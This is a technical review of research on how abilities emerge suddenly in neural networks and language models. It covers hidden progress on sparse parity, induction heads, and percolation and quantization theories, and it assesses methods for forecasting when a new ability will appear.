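Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task in which a partly correct solution scores no better than guessing. In this task, called sparse parity, each input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the correct output is the product of the numbers at a few positions, which the network has to identify. If 3 positions out of 50 matter, there are 19,600 possible combinations, and a network that uses two of the right positions and one wrong one still scores 50 per cent. Networks of many designs stayed near chance for most of their training and then quickly reached perfect scores.

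Two results count against explaining such a curve as a random search that eventually gets lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million training runs did. Success also came at similar times when the researchers repeated the training from the same starting weights with different examples.

Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant positions grow steadily more influential. The mathematics is simplest in an idealised network that splits the positions into three groups, each containing one relevant position. It takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. The weight on each relevant position then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two relevant weights. If all three start at 1, each has a growth rate of *w*², so its first doubling takes half the total time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth. With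 100 positions in each group, and the irrelevant weights staying at 1, accuracy rises as follows:

| Share of total time | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 75% | 4 | 51.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |

The weights follow the same rule throughout training, so accuracy can rise suddenly without a sudden change in how the network learns. The process is also a small example of self-amplifying growth, confined to a single training run. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance increased gradually while accuracy stayed at chance, and it distinguished real learning from training on random answers.

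### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied an abrupt change in 34 language models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). The change involves a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has marked each token with the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as coming after "Mrs". A head in a later layer, the induction head, attends to the token with that mark and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The circuit also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it does not depend on memorised phrases. It normally needs at least two layers, because the second head uses the output of the first.

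Induction heads also cause new mistakes. As they formed, models became better at predicting repeated names in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

Induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period the models became much better at in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. On a typical text, the correct 500th token went from being at most 1.16 times as probable as the correct 50th token to about 1.5 times as probable. The overall loss curve had a visible bump at this point, which is unusual because an ability that affects few tokens barely changes the average loss. For example,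 lowering the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand lowers the average by only 0.002.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could compare a token's predecessor with the current token. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models with only attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For their largest models, they had only correlational evidence from about 15 checkpoints. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence somewhat. When its researchers switched off the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, predictions on artificial sequences fell to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads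 made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

The abrupt formation of induction heads does not seem to need a special batch of data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to the heads and found that these examples were spread evenly through training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95 per cent of the examples in the period of the jump. As with grokking, the sudden change followed a steady accumulation.

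### A small model's first words

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes the stronger claim that learning to write words resembles a first-order transition, the physicists' term for one with a true jump, such as freezing. The researchers trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

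Around steps 230 to 250, several measures changed together while the loss curve stayed smooth. The average correct word grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply. "You" replaced "y" and "yo". The researchers also counted correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. For correct words, the ratio started near 1 and ended well below it. For incorrect words, it started well below 1 and ended near it.

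They interpret the peak in incorrect words as a barrier that the model had to cross, getting worse before it got better. Similar barriers occur in first-order transitions. For example, water can stay liquid below its freezing point because small ice crystals are unstable. But they counted how many different incorrect words the model produced, not what share of its words were incorrect. If a model makes 1,000 errors, all of them "th" or "yo", the count is two, and it rises to 500 if the model later makes only 500 errors but never repeats one. The peak could therefore appear while the model's output was becoming both more varied and more accurate.

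The swap in the ratios is also weak evidence, because smooth improvement would produce it too. If each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − *p* for correct words and *p* for incorrect ones. As accuracy rises from 5 to 90 per cent, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.95 to 0.1 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.05 to 0.9. Smooth improvement would not explain why word length rose so quickly, or why the ratio for correct words briefly returned towards 1.

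The study provides evidence that the model's writing reorganises quickly, but comparing this change to a first-order transition is premature. The researchers leave the decisive tests to future work, including tests of whether the change is sharper in larger models and of what happens inside the network. Such transitions are possible in theory. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives one for a single attention head, which abruptly begins copying tokens, without any precursor, once there is enough training data. That calculation is about which attention patterns best fit a given amount of data, so it does not rule out hidden progress during a training run.

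### Larger language models

Unlike these experiments, pretraining a language model involves thousands of skills at the same time and uses most texts only once. Many small jumps at different times can add up to a smooth loss curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) separated the loss into groups of examples that improved together and found abrupt improvements, in both arithmetic and English text, that the overall curve concealed.

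*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, improved on a grammar test from about 50 per cent accuracy, the level of guessing, to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The patterns of activity in its middle layers changed over the same period. This was a small part of a run of about 300 billion tokens, but by the end of it the model had seen 31 times as much text as at the start. In OLMo-1B, a similar model, the improvement came in stages.

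*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The heads appeared within roughly the first 2 per cent of training. In one Pythia head, the variety of outputs had increased tenfold by 0.5 billion tokens, before the head attended strongly to repeated sequences. That attention was still weak at 1.1 billion tokens but strong by 6.3 billion. However, this warning sign also rose abruptly, and it appeared in heads that went on to do other things.

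The circuit also kept changing after it formed. In each model, of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. OLMoE's two strongest early heads lost the function almost completely while others took it up, so an ability can remain stable even as the parts it depends on change.

Xu also found that the same kind of change can be steep in one model and gradual in another. Many attention heads end up attending mainly to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. In OLMo, the share of such heads rose from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. In OLMoE, which was trained on the same collection of text, the share rose gradually.

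It is less clear whether grokking itself occurs in pretraining. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE and found no single moment at which it began to generalise. They did find local delays, where scores on a group of test questions jumped after the loss on related training texts had levelled off. But they had grouped the questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, which makes a jump in each group almost inevitable. Their evidence from inside the model is more informative. After the loss on a text had levelled off, the model kept reorganising how it processed that text, and similar texts increasingly passed through the same experts.

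*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, cautions that internal changes and changes in behaviour need not happen together or be equally abrupt. It also notes that researchers usually work out their progress measures after training has finished. To get a warning from inside a new model, a developer would have to know which measure to watch before the ability appeared.

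## Which theories predict where an ability will appear?

To predict where an ability will appear, a theory must specify a control quantity, such as the amount of training data, and the value at which the ability appears. The main theories describe what a model learns in different ways: as a long list of separate skills, as combinations of skills, as a web of linked facts, or as the contents of a store with limited capacity. Several predict how a threshold moves when the data change, but none has specified in advance the size at which a large language model would gain a particular ability.

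### Skills learned in order of use

A model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows, even when some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reconciles the two by treating the smooth curve as the sum of many small jumps.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a model learns in indivisible units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and a model either has it or lacks it. The paper also assumes that training adds quanta in order of usefulness, which depends on how often each one helps to predict a token, and that these frequencies follow a power law. The *k*th most useful quantum then helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), where α is a positive number that depends on the text.

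According to the theory, a model learns a skill once its training data contain enough examples that require it, say 1,000. If the skill helps with one token in a million, the model needs a billion training tokens to learn it. If the number of parameters is the limit instead, and every skill takes up the same number of them, a model needs a hundred times as many parameters to learn the hundredth skill as to learn the first.

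The arithmetic is easiest with α = 1, so that frequencies fall as 1/*k*². The most common skill then helps with 61 per cent of tokens, the second with 15 per cent and the tenth with 0.6 per cent. Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that every missing skill adds the same loss to the tokens that depend on it. The reducible loss is then proportional to the share of tokens whose skill the model still lacks:

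| Skills learned | Tokens needed to learn the last of them | Share of tokens whose skill is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 39% |
| 10 | 160,000 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 16 million | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 billion | 0.061% |

After the first few skills, each tenfold increase in their number cuts the remaining loss almost exactly tenfold, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. The individual jumps are too small to see. Learning the hundredth skill removes only 0.006 per cent of the original reducible loss. For other values of α, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/*n*^α after *n* skills.

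Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data built to match its assumptions. They combined 500 versions of the sparse parity task, in which the answer depends on a few positions in a string, and made some versions much more common than others. As they enlarged the networks or the training sets, the average loss fell smoothly, but each version went from unlearned to learned at a particular scale, roughly from the most common to the least. The pattern was noisier when they varied network size, perhaps because the random starting weights influenced which versions a network learned.

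Their test on real language models was much weaker. Across six sizes of Pythia, each tenfold increase in parameters cut the loss by about 17 per cent, which corresponds to α = 0.083. The frequency of skills should therefore fall as 1/*k*^1.08. To estimate the frequencies, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which training would shift the weights in similar directions. Many groups made sense as skills. Group sizes fell roughly as 1/*k*^1.24, but the researchers put the uncertainty in that exponent at 0.2 or more. Exponents between 1.04 and 1.44 would fit loss curves that fall by 9 to 64 per cent per tenfold increase in size, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the theory.

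Most tokens also differed from the artificial tasks in that their loss fell at several model sizes rather than one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens draw on many skills, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might explain the pattern more simply. Even the sharp drops could be chance, since the researchers had only one training run at each size. The theory also treats skills as independent, although a network may need to learn some before others. It also assumes that larger networks differ only in having room for more skills, whereas in practice they also learn more from the same data.

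If the theory is right, a developer could forecast a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. But the developer would first have to identify the skill and know how many examples or parameters a model needs to learn one. The theory may also explain why scores jump on tests that depend on one skill, or on several with similar frequencies, but climb gradually on tests that need skills with widely different frequencies.

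### Abilities that combine several skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) examines how quickly a model learns to combine skills as its loss falls. It assumes that each short text draws on a random set of skills, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the text. In one example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the question is who "they" are. A model that cannot tell gives each group a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69, while a competent reader would have a loss of zero.

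Their central assumption is that the average loss on such questions closely tracks the model's reducible loss, which they call the excess. They take the size of that excess from a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the Chinchilla models, with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The formula gives a loss of 2.10 for 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, and 1.86 for ten times as many of each. The total loss falls by only 12 per cent, but the excess over 1.61 halves, from 0.49 to 0.25. In this theory, a small change in total loss can therefore go with a large change in what a model understands.

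Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of texts, and each text needs eight skills. Because every text mixes skills at random, the mistakes cannot be too concentrated in a few skills. Arora and Goyal's theorem implies that at least 80 per cent of skills have an error rate of about 31 per cent or less, even if every mistake counts against all eight skills in the text.

To extend the guarantee to pairs of skills, they join the texts two at a time. If scaling up has halved the model's error rate to 5 per cent, it errs on at most 10 per cent of joined texts, which was its error rate on single texts before. A joined text needs 16 random skills, or eight random pairs, so the calculation is the same as before, with pairs in place of single skills. Halving the excess loss therefore gives the model at least the same guarantee for pairs that it had for single skills. If each halving takes ten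 times the scale, groups of four skills take at most a hundred times the scale and groups of eight at most a thousand.

A model cannot have memorized all of these combinations. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion possible groups of four, far more than the number of texts in a training set. A model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways it did not see in training.

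Arora and Goyal's theory predicts how much larger a model must be to combine skills that a smaller model already has, but not when a model first gains the individual skills. They expect competence to improve gradually and prefer the term "slow emergence". Their argument is mathematical, and they did not test it by training models. Real training text covers many subjects, and the theory cannot predict how fast the loss on each will fall, so it gives no threshold for an ability in a particular subject, such as mathematics.

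Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, study a stricter kind of combination, in which an ability is missing until the model has every part of it. In their toy calculation, a model has the same chance, *p*, of learning each missing part at every training step, and never forgets one. After *t* steps, it has any given part with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*, and all *n* parts with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*. With a 1 per cent chance per step:

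| Parts needed | Steps for a 10% chance of having them all | Steps for a 50% chance | Steps for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 |

The threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, so going from 10 parts to 100 less than doubles the wait. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 220 steps for one part and about 300 for ten or a hundred. In this calculation, complex abilities look more abrupt only because performance stays flat for longer before it rises.

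Okawa and colleagues tested the idea on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The images showed circles or triangles, red or blue, large or small. The researchers trained the models on four of the eight combinations and asked them to draw the other four. The models got rough shapes and sizes right by the fourth pass through the data, but still drew most objects in red at the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, they could draw blue objects in combinations that differed from the nearest training images in one property. The ability to draw the small blue triangle, which differed in two, appeared suddenly around the fortieth pass.

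The researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. Adding them instead gave a smoother curve, much as partial credit does for arithmetic. But colour was clearly the limiting factor, because the models had mastered shape and size well before it. The small blue triangle therefore appeared suddenly both because the models learned colour late and because the researchers multiplied the probabilities.

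A similar order appeared with photographs of celebrities, sorted by gender, hair colour and whether the person was smiling, although the models produced one new combination before they had mastered those in the training data. Okawa and colleagues' formula assumes that a model learns each part separately, so it cannot account for failures that arise when the data tie properties together. In one test, a property value appeared in training only in small triangles. The model then drew triangles when the researchers asked for circles with that value, and further training on the missing combinations did not fix this.

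### Facts that join into a cluster

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an ability appears when separate facts become connected. Percolation theory describes how random links suddenly join into one large cluster, as when enough pores in a rock connect for water to run through it.

In this theory, each fact pairs an entity with a property. If a model has read that men walk, that men can be stoic and that lawyers walk, a path leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic". The model could then infer that a lawyer can be stoic without having read it. If it has seen "ring" only with "telephone", no path leads from "lawyer" to "ring". The theory assumes that a model can generalise to any pair that a path connects, however long the path.

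Let there be *N* entities and *M* properties, and let the model know each possible pair with probability *p*. To find the threshold, start with one entity and follow its links outwards:

1. Each entity has links to about *pM* properties.
2. Each of those properties has links to about *pN* other entities.
3. A round trip from entities to properties and back therefore multiplies the number of entities reached by about (*pN*)(*pM*).

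If this product is below 1, each round reaches fewer new entities than the last and the cluster stays small. If it is above 1, the cluster keeps growing until it includes a sizeable share of the graph. The threshold is therefore where (*pN*)(*pM*) = 1, or *p* = 1/√(*NM*).

With 900 entities and 400 properties, there are 360,000 possible pairs. The square root of 360,000 is 600, so the threshold is *p* = 1/600, and the model needs to know about 600 pairs for a large cluster to start forming. The standard equations for large random graphs give the size of the cluster beyond that point:

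| Pairs the model knows | Share of all possible pairs | Share of pairs that the large cluster connects |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.17% | 0% |
| 660 | 0.18% | 3% |
| 900 | 0.25% | 32% |
| 1,200 | 0.33% | 60% |
| 1,800 | 0.50% | 84% |

This is a continuous transition, like the loss of magnetisation in heated iron. The model's generalisation rises from the threshold without a jump, going from almost none to mostly complete as the number of known pairs triples. In a larger graph, the bend at the threshold is sharper, but the climb after it keeps the same proportions.

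Lubana and colleagues tested the theory by training a small language model on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties. They divided both equally among ten classes. Each entity could take only properties from its own class, and it appeared with a random 15 per cent of them. The model had to write sentences freely, put scrambled sentences in order and write sentences that contained given words.

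The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects and objects could go with which verbs, and soon improved at the other tasks. For most of this time, its score for matching entities to descriptive properties stayed only slightly above 10 per cent, the score for guessing at random among ten classes. After about 10,000 steps, this score began to climb faster, reaching 30 to 35 per cent. Memorising pairs could have produced a score of at most 20 per cent, so the model was generalising to pairs it had never seen.

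The theory also predicts how much later this turning point comes when there are more properties. The number of pairs at the threshold is *p* × *NM* = √(*NM*), and the number of pairs a model has been trained on should grow in proportion to its training steps, so generalisation should start after twice as many steps with four times as many properties. When the researchers varied the number of properties, the turning point moved with the square root of that number, including in a version with 1,800 entities.

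The formula predicts the absolute threshold much less well. Each class had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its threshold would be about 400 pairs, or 4,000 for all ten classes. The language made about 243,000 pairs available, 60 times as many. When generalisation began to improve rapidly, the model was already scoring about 15 per cent, which is what it would score only by memorising nearly all of those pairs. The formula therefore puts the turning point far too early, unless a model needs to see a pair many times before the link counts.

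Unscrambling sentences followed a different rule, which the theory doesn't explain. With four times as many properties, the model took eight times as many steps to improve, and nearly 16 times as many in the language with 1,800 entities. The researchers suspect that the model also had to learn a circuit for reordering words. They did not test the theory on a language model trained on ordinary text, for which nobody has a complete list of entities, properties and valid pairs.

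They also propose a stricter definition of emergence, which requires several tasks to improve together because the model has learned a structure they share. This gives experimenters something to measure besides the test score. In the artificial language, the share of grammatical sentences and the share of valid pairings serve as order parameters, and changes in them roughly predict when the other tasks will improve.

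### Storage capacity and other ideas from physics

Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, connects emergence to how much a network can store. The idea goes back to the Hopfield network, a set of simple units that can recall a stored pattern from part of it. In the classic version, recall of random patterns breaks down abruptly beyond about 140 patterns per 1,000 units. Newer versions, which are mathematically close to the attention mechanism in language models, can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the length of the vectors that represent them. If vectors of 100 numbers allow a million patterns, vectors of 200 numbers allow a trillion.

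Bai suggests that as a language model grows, the volume of knowledge it has stored passes a critical point and its abilities jump. For now this is an analogy, because Bai doesn't give the critical volume for any real model or derive how much knowledge a particular ability needs, and an exponential capacity formula doesn't by itself set a point where an ability would appear. Bai also cites a more specific result by Cui and co-authors, who calculated that a simplified attention layer switches abruptly from relying on the positions of tokens to relying on their meaning.

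Other simplified models also give definite thresholds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one in which each prompt contains examples of an unknown linear rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new case. The model memorises the rules if training covered only a few, but learns to work out new ones if it covered many. The boundary depends on ratios, so with twice as many input variables, the same behaviour requires twice as many rules, prompts twice as long and four times as many prompts. This prediction is numerical, but it is for a stripped-down form of attention and one kind of problem.

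Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, look for a condition that a network's design must meet for intelligence to emerge. They imagine adding layers, data and training steps without end, and count intelligence as emergent if performance settles to a definite limit. Whether it does depends on how much each block of layers can stretch the difference between two inputs. Over 1,000 blocks, stretching it by 1 per cent per block would enlarge it about 21,000 times, while shrinking it by 1 per cent per block would leave almost nothing. They conclude that emergence occurs only when the stretching factor is exactly 1. By their analysis, designs like GPT-2 satisfy the conditions for a limit and designs like GPT-1 do not.

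That claim about real architectures is testable, and their experiments support using the stretching factor to judge whether a deep network is stable. But the claim does not predict the size at which a model will learn to add or translate. Their definition also differs from the usual one, since performance could approach its limit smoothly without any ability appearing suddenly.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) considers properties that hold in the limit of unlimited scale, and counts such a property as emergent once its probability has permanently risen past a threshold chosen by the observer. If the probability falls short of certainty by at most 1/√*s* at scale *s*, for example, it must reach 90 per cent by a scale of 100 and 99 per cent by a scale of 10,000. The theory can therefore put an upper bound on the scale at which an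 ability emerges, but only after someone has measured the rate of improvement. That scale also depends partly on the observer's choice of threshold.

*Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) finds a phase transition in randomly generated sentences, using statistics that physicists apply to magnets. The process that generates the sentences does not learn, so the result has no direct bearing on when a trained model will gain an ability.

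The physics would be more than an analogy if researchers could show that a network reorganises at the threshold. Krakauer and colleagues cite unpublished work by Guth and Ménard as a persuasive example. In some networks, the test loss falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Guth and Ménard found that, at the peak, the statistics of the weights change from an exponential pattern to one with no characteristic scale. This finding links a change in performance to a measurable change inside the network, but it does not forecast an ability.

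### Observations that would separate the theories

The theories differ on whether skills are indivisible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) applies percolation theory to the structure of the training data, and recovers what appears to be the quantisation model as a special case. But it suggests that networks learn many units gradually and in parallel. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, describes an account by Nam and co-authors in which each skill follows a smooth S-shaped curve during training, which makes it seem to switch on.

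Researchers could test this by training the same model from many random seeds, saving very frequent checkpoints and tracking the loss on individual tokens. If skills are indivisible, the loss in each run should fall in steps that stay sharp however closely the checkpoints are spaced. If networks learn gradually, closely spaced checkpoints should show slopes instead of steps.

The theories also disagree about what sets the threshold. If an artificial language in which every valid pair of entity and property is equally common is given four times as many properties, each pair becomes four times as rare. The quantisation model then predicts that learning takes four times as much data, if each pair is a separate skill. Percolation predicts that generalisation begins with only twice as much. Lubana and colleagues' results on matching entities to properties favour percolation. The skill could instead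 be defined as recognising a whole class, but classes are as common as before, so the quantisation model would predict no change in the threshold. Without an independent way to identify skills, the model can fit too many outcomes.

Researchers can test the theories about combinations of skills by doubling the number of skills a task needs while keeping each skill equally common. Under Okawa and colleagues' formula, going from 10 skills to 20 lengthens the wait for the ability by only about a quarter. Arora and Goyal's theorem allows the doubling to require up to ten times the scale. Faster learning would not contradict the theorem, because it guarantees only a minimum amount of progress. But if the wait grew by much more than a quarter, that would count against Okawa and colleagues' assumption that a model learns the skills independently.

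## Can an ability be forecast before it appears?

To forecast an ability, researchers need some sign of it in models that still seem to lack it, and a score at chance level provides almost none. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25 per cent on average, but with 1,000 questions luck typically shifts the score by about 1.4 points either way. Telling a guessing model from one with a true accuracy of 26 per cent would therefore take about 7,500 questions. When models have to write out their own answers, guessing usually scores zero, and many small models also score zero.

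Flat scores are also consistent with too many outcomes to support a forecast. If every model up to 10 billion parameters scores at chance, the ability could appear at 11 billion, at a trillion or never. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable new abilities are, and that it is not yet clear whether newer forecasting methods will help. In most of these methods, researchers look for a measurement that starts to change before the score does.

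### Counting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, look for correct answers that a model rarely produces. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until *r* of them are correct. If this takes *K* samples, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. They set *r* to 1 or 2 and gave up on a question after about 100,000 samples.

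Suppose a model's true success rate is 1 in 10,000. The chance that it produces no correct answer in *n* samples is 0.9999^*n*:

| Samples | Chance of seeing no correct answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

A tester therefore needs about 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of distinguishing this rate from zero. Measuring it to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 100 successes, or a million samples. Stopping at the first success inflates the average estimate to about 9 in 10,000, because an early success occasionally gives a very high estimate. Stopping at the second success reduces the average to about 2 in 10,000.

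Hu and colleagues extrapolate by assuming that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls towards zero as a power of model size, *N*. The success rate is then e^(−*cN*^−α), where *c* and α depend on the task. Each tenfold increase in size divides the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same factor. If the rate is 0.01 per cent at 100 million parameters and 1 per cent at 1 billion, that factor is 2, and the predicted rates are 10 per cent at 10 billion and 32 per cent at 100 billion.

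They trained two series of models on different data and used those with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion:

| Test | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emojis), second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

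The first result was probably partly luck. These predictions come from fitting a curve to each question, and a simpler fit to the average score missed by 9 per cent on the same test. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used in the fit.

PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses far outnumber the rare real successes. The formula also failed on five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns in the prompt. Success rates accelerated faster than it allows, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues did not predict these curves, but could fit them afterwards by assuming that two circuits compete inside the model.

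*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested how far ahead such forecasts work. Its target was the pass@k of the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, on 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Forecasts for one or 100 attempts became reliable once the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts needed models with about a thirtieth. The error for one or 100 attempts then levelled off at around 10 per cent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true rate were 1 per cent, that error would give a forecast of 0.6 or 1.6 per cent.

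*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the number of queries rather than model size. It extrapolates from the test queries most likely to trigger an unwanted behaviour to the far larger number of queries a model receives in use. This works only if the test queries resemble the later ones.

### Fine-tuning as a probe

A model that fails a task when it sees only a few examples in a prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning moves the threshold to weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. They treat the score as flat until the pretraining loss falls to a threshold *E*, and as rising in a straight line from there. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

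*E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*

Snell and colleagues get the constants *k*, α and *C* by fitting the formula to many fine-tuned models. They then extend the curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt to forecast when models will succeed without fine-tuning.

Suppose *E* = 1.6 + 0.2 log₁₀ *D*. The threshold is then a loss of 2.4 with 10,000 examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 can observe all three thresholds. For a prompt with 10 examples, the formula gives a threshold of 1.8, which the developer's models have not yet reached.

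Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model, with 3 billion parameters, and checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion. They measured the lead by comparing the compute behind the earliest successful forecast with that of the first model past the threshold:

| Test | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3-fold |
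| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9-fold |

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss, which is a generous margin. By the formula for the Chinchilla models, the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model falls by about 0.1 when its training text grows from 200 billion to 1 trillion tokens, which takes five times the compute. Many of the forecasts that used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were much closer than 0.1, but the margin affects the claims about how far ahead an ability can be forecast. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though it was based on more compute than the earliest successful one.

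Snell and colleagues also forecast the threshold for APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored at most 0.16 per cent. They put it at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters. They contrast their fourfold lead with OpenAI's thousandfold lead in forecasting some of GPT-4's scores, where the smaller models were already past the threshold.

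It is unclear why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up the formation of a new mechanism, or it might bring out one that the model already has. Snell and colleagues suspect that the method will work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Comparing many models on shared scales

Training a series of models for each forecast is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 public models from 21 families. It applied principal component analysis to their scores on standard benchmarks, to find the few combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. A single axis of general ability explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Adding one axis for reasoning and one for programming raised this to about 97 per cent.

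Within a family, a model's position on the main axis rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. To predict a new task, Ruan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve in which the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are a weighted sum of the three positions. If each step up in ability adds 2 to the log-odds, a model that starts at 1 per cent success goes to 7, 36 and then 80 per cent, so its score seems to rise suddenly even though the same rule applies throughout.

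Ruan and colleagues tested this on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, which were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and two arithmetic tasks. For the first two, they fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 others. They set a lower compute limit for the arithmetic tasks because too many of the weaker models had already mastered them. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts from compute alone. They also published their curves in advance, and these remained accurate for models released later, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

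However, some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance, so the curves were fitted to data that included the start of the rise. The method also requires the new model's scores on other benchmarks, or a separate forecast of them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) provides such a forecast by extrapolating general ability from release dates. In tests on 38 past models, the best version of its method had a typical error of 8 percentage points for the leading models, compared with 12 or 13 for predictions made directly from compute or release date.

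"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities", published in February 2025, predicted scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. It predicted 54 per cent for models in a simple set-up and 87 per cent for models with the best supporting software. The two forecasts differ because scores depend heavily on the set-up. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33 per cent in the simple set-up and 62 per cent in the best public one.

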